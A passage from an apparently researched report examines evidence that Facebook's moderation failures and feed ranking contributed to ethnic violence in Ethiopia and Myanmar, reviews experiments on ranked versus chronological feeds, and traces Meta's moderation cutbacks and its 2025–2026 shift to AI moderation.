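Of all the cases from Myanmar and Ethiopia, Meareg's has the clearest link between specific posts and a killing. Neighbours told Abrham that the attackers kept referring to the Facebook post, and police told Meareg's widow that they had called him "junta". Both accounts are second-hand, and Abrham is suing Meta in Kenya. But the posts showed the professor's face and gave his workplace and neighbourhood, and commenters discussed attacking him.

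Facebook's failure to remove the posts is well documented, but the case is much weaker evidence of amplification. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people saw the posts, or how many saw them because of ranking. The ranking formula gave comments a high weight, so the comments may have pushed the posts up the feed, but a page with 50,000 followers could have reached plenty of people in Bahir Dar even if the feed had been chronological. Deleting the posts on 14 October would have been too late to keep them from everyone who meant Meareg harm, but it would have stopped new readers from finding them during the next twenty days.

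### Fisseha Tekle and Itsay Assefa

Fisseha Tekle, a researcher at Amnesty who lives in Kenya, is the other individual suing Meta there. From May 2020, users attacked him over his reports on abuses in Ethiopia. He says the attacks came from Tigrayans when he wrote about violence against the Amhara, and from pro-government Amhara when he wrote about violence against Tigrayans. The worst attacks came in February 2021, after someone leaked Amnesty's report on a massacre in the Tigrayan town of Axum. Posts called him a traitor, and some users urged people to hunt him down. When he reported posts, he got no response or, after a long delay, a message that they broke no rule. He avoids other Ethiopians in Kenya and doesn't think it is safe to go home.

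Itsay Assefa was a Tigrayan businessman in Oromia. In December 2020 a Facebook news page called Negarit named him among nine people it accused of helping an Oromo rebel group, and asked readers to pass the list to the police and intelligence services. Militiamen killed him and his son Dawit at home in late 2022. His daughter says relatives heard the killers repeat the accusations from Facebook. The two years between the accusations and the killings leave much more room for other explanations than the three weeks in Meareg's case, because the accusations could have spread around a small town by word of mouth. But some of the posts were still online in May 2023.

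### The Raya Kobo post

In late July 2021 an Ethiopian Facebook user wrote in Amharic that TPLF fighters had killed and raped people in Raya Kobo and other towns in Amhara, and that Tigrayan civilians were leading the fighters from door to door. The post stayed up for about a day and received nearly 5,000 views and over 30 shares. One commenter called for people to "stand together for revenge".

The Amharic classifier predicted that many people would see the post, but its score for breaking the rules was too low for automatic deletion. The software sent it to a reviewer partly by chance, because Facebook was sampling posts with both high and low scores to improve the classifier. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers in turn decided that the post was hate speech. After the Oversight Board took the case, Facebook decided that the reviewers had been wrong and restored the post.

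On 14 December 2021 the Board told Meta to delete the post again, this time as an unverifiable rumour that could lead to violence. The author wasn't in Raya Kobo and gave no evidence, and journalists couldn't check his story because of the communications blackout. The Board thought blaming an ethnic group for atrocities during an ethnic war was likely to bring reprisals. It also asked Meta to commission an independent assessment of how its platforms had spread hatred in Ethiopia, finish it within six months and publish it in full.

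In January 2022, Meta added a response to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Situation* (2021), saying that it had deleted the post but disagreed with the Board's reasoning. Meta argued that the Board was holding ordinary people to "a journalistic publishing standard" and that victims in a war zone can rarely prove what they have seen. A spokesman for the Board replied that such rumours could lead to "grave harm to people" (quoted in Culliford, 2022).

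Meta had a point, because a rule against unproven reports would also have silenced some true ones. Amnesty later found that Tigrayan forces had killed and raped civilians in Amhara. The post's claim about Tigrayan civilians was more dangerous, and the Board could not confirm it for Raya Kobo. But Meta's position relied on trusted partners warning it when a rumour was false or likely to get someone hurt, and partners had given it such a warning about Meareg three months earlier. One of them, the Network Against Hate Speech, said Meta often failed to answer its messages and left flagged posts up for months. A partner whom Amnesty calls Gelila said staff judged posts by standards "very far from what is happening on the ground".

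Meta said it would consider whether the assessment was feasible. It had already completed a human rights assessment before the 2021 elections, but published only a summary of the steps it had taken. The Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024) noted that Meta now described the Board's recommendation as work it already did, but had published nothing to demonstrate this.

### Fourteen advertisements

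In February 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and *The Observer* reported that Facebook was full of posts inciting violence against Tigrayans. One influencer had called on people to "cleanse" Amhara territory of the "junta". The investigation also drew on accounts from survivors, who blamed activists on Facebook for inciting massacres. It documented posts that Facebook had left up, but Amnesty's account of the investigation includes no data on how far they spread or why. In its general response that year, Meta said it had spent more than two years improving its ability to catch hateful posts in the main Ethiopian languages.

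The campaign group Global Witness, the legal non-profit Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen tested that ability. According to Global Witness' *Now is the time to kill*, they took 12 of the worst Amharic posts that users had already reported to Facebook. The posts called for people to be killed, starved or driven out, or compared them to animals. Four targeted the Amhara, four the Oromo and four Tigrayans. The testers submitted each text as an advertisement on a plain background, scheduled for a future date so that they could withdraw it before anyone saw it.

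Facebook approved all 12 ads containing hate speech that Global Witness submitted as a test. Ortutay (2022), in *Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech*, wrote that the test "couldn't have been much easier". When Global Witness told Facebook, the company admitted that it should have rejected the ads. A week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook approved them within hours.

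Fourteen advertisements is a small sample, but the system was probably catching fewer than one in five of this kind. If it had caught one in five, and each decision had been independent, the chance of all 14 getting through would have been about 4% (0.8¹⁴). Facebook had also deleted seven of the first 12 texts when they were ordinary posts, so its advertising system was approving words that the company had already judged unacceptable.

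Meta replied that both machines and people make mistakes, and that it can review advertisements again after they go live. The test couldn't show whether a later review would have caught the test advertisements. Facebook may also check advertisements and posts with different systems, though it says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard. The test is strong evidence that detection in Amharic was poor in June 2022, nineteen months into the war, but it provides no evidence about ranking.

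### Amnesty's evidence on amplification

Amnesty's 2023 report makes the fullest case that Facebook contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. Between February and July that year, its researchers interviewed six people affected by the posts and nine specialists, and studied the leaked Facebook Papers. They concluded that Facebook had failed to remove incitement and had "actively amplified" it. Amnesty has some stake in the outcome, since it employs Fisseha and is an interested party in the Kenyan case.

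Amnesty concludes too quickly that Facebook's algorithms must have ranked and spread the viral posts against Tigrayans because they decide what everybody sees. The algorithms also rank posts that hardly anyone sees, and a post with 8,000 shares from a prime minister with millions of followers might have done nearly as well in a chronological feed. Some members of the Oversight Board faced the same lack of information in the Raya Kobo case. They noted that it is difficult to judge measures milder than deletion when Meta doesn't disclose whether its design has amplified harmful posts.

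Even so, the evidence of amplification is stronger for Ethiopia than for Myanmar. Most of the leaked documents date from 2019 to 2021, so they describe roughly the system that Ethiopians were using during the war, and several mention Ethiopia. The best evidence is the staff's finding that limits on resharing had worked there. If slowing reshares reduced the spread of dangerous posts, Facebook's usual system must have been giving them extra reach. Facebook hasn't published the figures, so the size of the effect is unknown, and the reshare button may account for some of it along with the ranking formula.

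Meta told Amnesty that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the findings but could not say more because of the lawsuit. In an earlier letter it listed improvements, including simpler reporting tools, more Ethiopian reviewers, better detection software and staff visits to Addis Ababa in 2022 and 2023. It also told the BBC that it was still improving its ability to catch harmful posts in the main Ethiopian languages, according to Africanews (2023). These replies concern moderation, and Meta gave Amnesty no figures that could be used to test the claim about ranking.

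### Armies, officials and other media

Facebook can only have played a small part in much of the war's worst violence. In Western Tigray, Amhara officials and security forces drove Tigrayans from their homes in what Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch called ethnic cleansing. Officials openly discussed the removals in several towns, and the government had cut off the region's internet. Soldiers from all the armies involved committed war crimes, and they had orders, weapons and grievances that did not come from Facebook.

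The government also had other ways to spread hatred. Abiy announced the offensive on national television. Radhika Coomaraswamy, a member of the UN commission that investigated the war, said that state officials and the media had "actively promulgated" ethnic hostility. If state broadcasters and the prime minister repeated the same message, removing it from Facebook would have reduced people's exposure to it but not ended it.

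Supporters of both sides, many of them abroad, also ran hashtag campaigns on Twitter. Coordinated accounts can push a hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics, where people who don't follow them will see it. In November 2021 Twitter temporarily switched off that list in Ethiopia because of the danger of violence, and Meta announced its limit on reshares the same month. Both companies evidently thought their own features might increase the danger, though neither has published data on whether the changes helped.

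Facebook's influence is more plausible where ordinary people chose how to act. In November 2021 security forces went from house to house in Addis Ababa arresting Tigrayans, and vigilantes helped by checking identity cards in the street. Lucy Kassa believes that people reported their Tigrayan neighbours to the police because activists on Facebook had told them not to trust Tigrayans. Freweyni Itsay, Itsay Assefa's daughter, said that some of her colleagues in the city believed whatever they read on Facebook. These are the impressions of people the campaign targeted, and the informers may equally have been influenced by the government.

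The government and the TPLF agreed to stop fighting on 2 November 2022. In October 2023 the UN commission found that hate speech, particularly online, had made people targets of incitement and calls to violence. It also found signs that Facebook had responded too slowly and with too few staff. It did not try to measure how much discrimination and violence online hatred had caused, and recommended an independent investigation of that question.

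## 2021–2026: Experiments on whether ranking spreads harmful posts

When the UN commission asked for an independent study of the effects of online hatred in Ethiopia, researchers elsewhere already had methods for this. Some compared a ranked feed with an alternative to see which posts each showed people, some altered people's feeds to see whether their opinions changed, and others compared violence in places with more and less social media. Almost all the experiments on ranking used American volunteers, often around an election, so they apply to Myanmar and Ethiopia only by analogy.

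### Angrier than time order

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recorded the Twitter feeds of 806 American users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate every tweet.

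The ranked tweets were angrier than tweets in time order by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary, and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. If ratings followed a bell curve, the typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in time order and more hostile than about 59%. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

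These differences don't prove that the ranking worked against people's wishes, because someone may follow an account and want only its angriest tweets. The researchers therefore also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets shown in time order. The ranking seems to have shown them political tweets that they reacted to but would rather not have seen. The study doesn't account for any long-term influence of the ranking on whom people followed.

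The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets attacking the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This suggests that asking Facebook users what they liked might not have protected the Rohingya, because most users in Myanmar were not Rohingya and some would have asked for more posts attacking the group.

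Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated why feeds depart from what people say they want. They asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. On a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), posts from accounts that users followed scored 0.30 for agreement with their values, while what the ranking promoted from those accounts scored −0.15. Posts about security, tradition and obeying rules did well, while posts about caring for others did badly.

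The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Twitter's ranking gave replies much more weight than likes. Someone who replies to denounce a post may therefore get more posts like it. Activists in Myanmar described the same thing happening with Facebook's anti-hate stickers in 2014. The evidence is thin because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those actions were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

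### Facebook in time order for three months

The largest experiments on Facebook itself date from the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the normal ranking. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

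Americans with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abuse. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that time order cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half. This is probably the most relevant outside result for the charge that Facebook's ranking spreads harmful posts, and it comes from the United States, where the company's detection software worked best.

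Ranked feeds showed users less content from untrustworthy sources than chronological feeds did, because Meta demoted sources that repeatedly shared false stories. Demotion depends on someone checking the stories, so ranking would have had much less of an advantage in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where Facebook had few fact-checkers and no misinformation classifier.

After three months, the time-ordered feed had made no detectable difference to people's political views, their knowledge of politics or their feelings about the other party. In a companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed every reshared post. People saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their opinions hardly changed. They also saw more uncivil content, according to Platformer. These results seem to conflict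 with Facebook's finding that limits on resharing had worked in Ethiopia. But Facebook limited long chains of reshares, while the researchers removed all reshares, including news articles shared by friends.

### Emergency measures during the experiment

The time-ordered experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its feed around the election, which altered the normal ranking the researchers were using for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the published paper had not reported this.

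Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in time order. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranking would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than time order. (If time order scores 100, the ranked feed scored 59 with the changes and would have scored about 78 without them.) The changes covered only part of the experiment, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 41%.

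The criticism may matter more for hate speech. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024), Jackson, a former congressional investigator, describes 12 of the 63 changes from a leaked memo. One lowered posts in the feed in proportion to software's estimate of how likely they were to be hate speech or incitement. Another stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old. The company dropped many of the measures in early December and brought some back after the attack on the US Capitol in January. While in place, the measures should have reduced hateful posts in the ranked feed, so Facebook's usual ranking may have compared even worse with chronological order than the experiment suggested.

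According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much (Courthouse News). *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects more broadly to academics relying on a company's own classifiers and categories, because others then can't repeat the work.

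A later paper from the same project appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney summarises it in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Across 231 million American Facebook accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. But 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of this material, and for the most exposed 2.5% it made up about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. Sophie Zhang had told the British parliamentary committee to look for this kind of concentration. The researchers then removed these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. None of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed, even among the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for that group were less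 precise.

Rizoiu calls the experiment good science but thinks the dose was small, at about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so the Myanmar army's fan pages would have counted as trustworthy for years.

### Switching ranking on

The 2020 experiments took ranking away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of giving ranking to people who had been using a time-ordered feed. X let its users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

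The ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. For example, 41% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The views of people who moved the other way didn't change.

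The researchers think the difference comes from whom people follow. Users who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and those activists' posts then appeared in their time-ordered feeds too. By the end, these users' time-ordered feeds held about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. So an experiment that only turns ranking off can miss much of what ranking has already done, a problem Lum and Lazovich had shown in a simulation.

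Another possible explanation is that people who go out of their way to choose time order react differently to ranking. Only 24% of participants had been using time order before the experiment. The result may also be particular to X, whose owner has political views. Still, Facebook's new users in Myanmar were more like the people who switched ranking on. They started with empty feeds and few habits, and Facebook suggested whom and what to follow.

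### Moving hostile posts up and down

Some researchers have moved only certain posts and left the rest of the feed alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind on X, which *Science* published in 2025. The researchers' browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for eight signs of hostility to political opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any political post with at least four. In one part of the experiment the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them.

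The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Everyone's feed stayed the same for the first three days. Those who then saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds hadn't changed. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. People also reported more anger while scrolling through the more hostile feed, though this didn't last.

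This is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about a group, but weaker evidence that engagement ranking promotes such posts. The researchers found that people reacted more to political posts than to others, but no more to hostile political posts than to moderate ones. A ranking that favours political posts would therefore promote hostile and moderate ones alike. Other research suggests that hostility does increase engagement. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to estimate how rude and hostile posts affect engagement, and a later research team cites a field experiment of this kind as causal evidence that toxic posts get more engagement.

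*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest of these trials, which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some ranked posts that showed curiosity or compassion higher, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Use of Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day, but use of X rose by 19 seconds, so a less divisive feed need not reduce use much. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence.

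Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a similar test. One feed reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

The changes in all these experiments are small, as people who doubt that ranking matters can fairly point out. But a survey of average opinion is a poor way to look for a cause of mob violence, because a small number of people can carry it out. Suppose a ranking system made one user in 10,000 willing to join an attack. That would be 1,000 of the roughly 10 million people using Facebook in Myanmar in mid-2016, but only about one of the 9,386 people in the largest experiment, too few for a survey to detect. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that any such people exist.

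### From opinions to attacks

A few economists have measured violence directly, though without separating the effects of ranking from those of the rest of the platform. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. They compared towns where many people used Facebook with similar towns where fewer did, and tracked the weekly number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party.

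Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of 100 towns with many Facebook users and a group of 100 with few each have two attacks in a quiet week. In a week with many posts against refugees, the first group has five attacks and the second has three. Both groups got the same national news, so the second group's one extra attack is a rough estimate of the effect of the news alone. The first group had three extra attacks, and the other two may be due to Facebook or to something else about those towns. Müller and Schwarz therefore also looked at internet and Facebook outages. During the outages, the link between hostile posts and attacks weakened or disappeared, which is hard to explain if Facebook had no effect on attacks.

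The study's measure of Facebook use was crude. Facebook didn't publish usage figures for each town, so the study relied partly on the locations of people who interacted with Nutella's Facebook page. An outage also shuts off everything at once, including ranking, suggested groups, private messages and the ability to post, so Facebook might have had the same effect without ranking.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied the Russian network VK in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019). Cities with more VK users might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked for a cause of higher VK use that was unrelated to hatred. VK's first users were mostly students at St Petersburg's state university, so cities that happened to have sent more students when VK's founder studied there adopted the network earlier. The researchers compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few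 years earlier or later.

More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist parties had already been popular. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find one another. This fits the view that Facebook made existing hatred in Rakhine more dangerous better than the view that it created the hatred. But the finding is about access to a social network and doesn't show whether ranking contributed, since people can also find like-minded neighbours on a site that doesn't rank posts.

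Studies outside Europe address the question less directly. In *Facebook Causes Protests*, Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina used the dates when Facebook became available in each language and found that protests increased where people spoke a newly added language. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) found more political violence in African areas with mobile phone coverage, using data from a time when few people there were on Facebook. Estimates of Facebook's effect in Myanmar therefore have to account for the effect of mobile phones, which arrived at the same time.

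Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to stay off Facebook during the week in 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. Those who stayed off ended up with a less favourable view of other ethnic groups than those who kept using it, particularly in places where they had little chance of meeting members of those groups. Facebook may have been their only contact with them. The effect would depend on what people saw on the site, and in Bosnia in 2019 no army was posting incitement there on a large scale.

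### Why these methods fail in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Nobody has published a comparable study of ranking, or of Facebook's effect on violence, in either country, partly for practical reasons. The browser extensions work on computers, and most people in Myanmar and Ethiopia use Facebook on phones. Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds in mobile apps even in the United States. Researchers also need to label thousands of posts in the local language, and until recently they had little software to help with Burmese or Tigrinya.

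Outages don't help either. They were useful in Germany because they were not a response to attacks on refugees. In Mandalay in 2014 and in Ethiopia in 2020, governments cut off access because violence was already happening or because they were about to start a war. A researcher who compared days with and without Facebook would find violence on the days without it and might conclude that Facebook had prevented violence. Shutdowns also stop people from reporting attacks, so the violence goes uncounted.

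Researchers could learn little about Myanmar from launch dates, because about 7.5 million people there were already using Facebook by the time it had a Burmese interface in 2015. Comparing townships would also miss the many soldiers who came from elsewhere.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can ask Americans to read more insults about the other party for a week, but it would have been wrong to show people in Amhara more incitement against Tigrayans during the war. Reducing exposure would be easier to defend, but researchers would still have to recruit volunteers where the authorities were arresting people for their posts. A company can run such a test on its own users without recruiting anyone, and Facebook's staff did so.

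### Data that only Meta has

Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026, finding posts through keyword searches, tips and the platforms' own recommendations. It had to give up measuring amplification because its researchers had no reliable way of telling how widely the software had recommended the posts, and the companies publish no figures on harmful content for individual countries. The lack of data also affects legal judgements, because the UN's Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to when speech becomes incitement, includes how widely a statement spread among its criteria.

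With enough money, outside researchers could use dummy accounts to test what Facebook now recommends in Burmese or Amharic. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method on TikTok for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They had the accounts watch videos favouring one party and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. A test like this would not reveal what Facebook showed real users in August 2017. For that, researchers need records that only Meta is likely to have.

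| Question | Data needed | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Facebook's software spread the Myanmar army's posts in 2017? | Views of each post from followers, reshares and suggestions, and the same for harmless Burmese posts | Meta |
| Would time order have spread them less? | All the posts available to a sample of users on particular days, with the score each post received | Meta, if it kept them |
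| Did limits on resharing help in Ethiopia? | Views of inflammatory posts with and without the limits | Meta |
| Did places that saw more hatred have more violence? | Views by district and week, and attacks by place and date | Meta for the views; UN investigators and conflict monitors for the attacks |

Meta could release most of this as totals, without revealing what any one person had read. The harmless posts in the first row are essential for comparison, as they would be for the figure on Wirathu's video. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) calls more generally for larger experiments combined with models of how the effects arise, because knowing the average effect of quitting a platform gives engineers and regulators little idea of what to change.

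The closest thing to a proper trial in Myanmar and Ethiopia may be a reshare experiment that Facebook staff planned for most of the highest-risk countries. If it went ahead, Meta has an unpublished randomised comparison of inflammatory posts under different rankings, in places where people were being killed.

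## 2022–2026: Moderation is cut back

The staff who planned the reshare experiment did integrity work, which Facebook had been hiring for since 2018. In November 2022 Meta began laying off staff across the company. By May 2023 it was cutting 21,000 jobs in all, according to Nix's Washington Post article *As Meta keeps cutting jobs, some warn misinformation could surge*. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency" and said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Many of the people who wrote hate speech rules or followed events in particular countries were in those other roles.

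One employee told Nix that the danger was "a steady degradation of the processes that nobody thinks about because they work". Brian Fishman, who once led Meta's work against terrorist and hate groups, also worried about losing capacity but said he had left partly because the organisation had become "slow and bloated". Meta said it was still investing in safety.

In April 2023, Meta laid off most of a misinformation team of about 50 people, according to International Business Times' *Most Of Meta's Anti-Misinformation Team Laid Off Amid Oversight Board Call Out*, and moved the rest to other safety teams. In May, it laid off security, privacy and integrity staff and dropped a fact-checking tool it had been testing, according to Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* (2023).

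The most important loss for Ethiopia came in March 2023, four months after the peace agreement, when the contractor Sama gave up moderation. Sama said it wanted to concentrate on labelling data, so this was not one of Meta's own cuts. Meta told the news site Context that users would notice no difference, but gave no details about a replacement. Campaigners wanted Meta to hire all 260 Nairobi moderators itself.

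### The end of CrowdTangle

On 14 August 2024, Meta also shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that had let outsiders follow what was spreading on Facebook. Facebook bought it in 2016 and offered it free to researchers and journalists, who could use it to search public posts and see how pages and groups had grown. Before the shutdown, Meta stopped admitting new users and disbanded the team behind the tool. More than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions asking for a delay, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

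Meta had argued that CrowdTangle led to inaccurate and incomplete reports about Facebook, according to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024). Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at universities and other non-profit bodies, who may publish graphs and tables but no personal data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) pointed out that a journalist who used the library to find someone inciting violence could not name that person. The Bureau had itself done this kind of work on Ethiopia in 2022. CrowdTangle could show outsiders that a page was growing suspiciously fast, but it would not have settled the argument about amplification, because it mainly showed how people had reacted to posts, not why the posts had appeared on their screens.

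### "More speech and fewer mistakes"

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, which users write. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules, allowing some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to remove. Its software would look only for "illegal and high-severity violations", and Meta would mostly wait for users to report anything else. The company also brought political posts back into people's feeds, reversing its policy of the previous few years, and moved moderation teams from California to Texas.

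In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented this as a return to the company's "roots around free expression" and complained that governments and the established media had "pushed to censor more and more". Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* treated the move as a political surrender. The week before, Joel Kaplan had replaced Nick Clegg as head of global affairs. Wynn-Williams blames Kaplan, a Republican, for refusing to hire a Myanmar specialist.

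Complaints about moderation mistakes predated Trump's victory, and many of Meta's critics shared them. Facebook's staff had found that most of its terrorism flags on Arabic posts were wrong. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automatic flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes" and hoped the company would apply its new tolerance evenly. The free-speech group FIRE noted that the changes closely followed its 2024 recommendations. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, also praised the changes and wanted them to outlast the politics of the moment.

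### What happened to removals and errors

In August 2025 Meta reported that it had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). Worldwide figures that Human Rights Myanmar took from Meta's reports may show how. The figures in the last column are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the removals by the share that Meta did not find first.

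| Facebook posts removed for | Period | Removals | Found by Meta before a user report | Removed after user reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | July–December 2024 | 11.5 million | 98% | about 0.2 million |
| Violence and incitement | July–December 2025 | 1.4 million | 71–81% | 0.3–0.4 million |
| Hateful conduct | July–December 2024 | 12.2 million | 95% | about 0.6 million |
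| Hateful conduct | July–December 2025 | 2.5 million | 66–74% | 0.7–0.9 million |

Removals after user reports rose slightly, so the whole fall came from Meta removing fewer of the posts it found itself. A company that removes 80% fewer posts will make roughly 80% fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement hasn't improved. Past mistakes can't explain the whole fall either. If half of the hateful conduct removals in late 2024 had been wrong, the other 6.1 million would still be more than twice what Facebook removed a year later, though the looser rules now allow some of those posts.

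Meta's first published worldwide error rate, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), was about one in ten removals. By mid-2026 the rate on Facebook was about 9%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). There is no comparable worldwide figure from before the change. Meta also estimated that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of the "hundreds of billions" of posts people made on Facebook and Instagram in three months. For 200 billion posts, that could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals, so Meta's worry about mistakes was reasonable.

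The error rate covers only posts that Meta removed. For posts it missed, the company again points to prevalence (the share of views), which it says stayed steady in most areas. Violent and graphic content was an exception, rising from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It reached 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta has variously blamed its own efforts to reduce mistakes, new training for the reviewers who label samples, and world events. This category is separate from hate speech. Steady prevalence for hate speech would be hard to interpret, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count.

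In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats against American lawmakers on Facebook had risen sharply since the change. The group attributed the rise to a combination of looser rules and more political posts in people's feeds, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. American politics may also have become angrier for unrelated reasons. A month later Meta denied that the policy had increased antisemitic posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

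### AI takes over from reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would do much more of its moderation. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says they can keep up with changing regional code words, which could help a great deal with words like "junta", whose meaning shifted during the Ethiopian war. However, the test results in the announcement were for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and Meta did not break them down by language.

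The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would use fewer contractors. In May the company announced that it would lay off 8,000 more people, including integrity staff, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year (heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times). Insiders said the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI. Meta denied this and said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

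Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described people who had lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and could often appeal only to another AI system. Meta had said in March that humans would make the final decision on such appeals.

### Hate speech in Myanmar, August 2025 to July 2026

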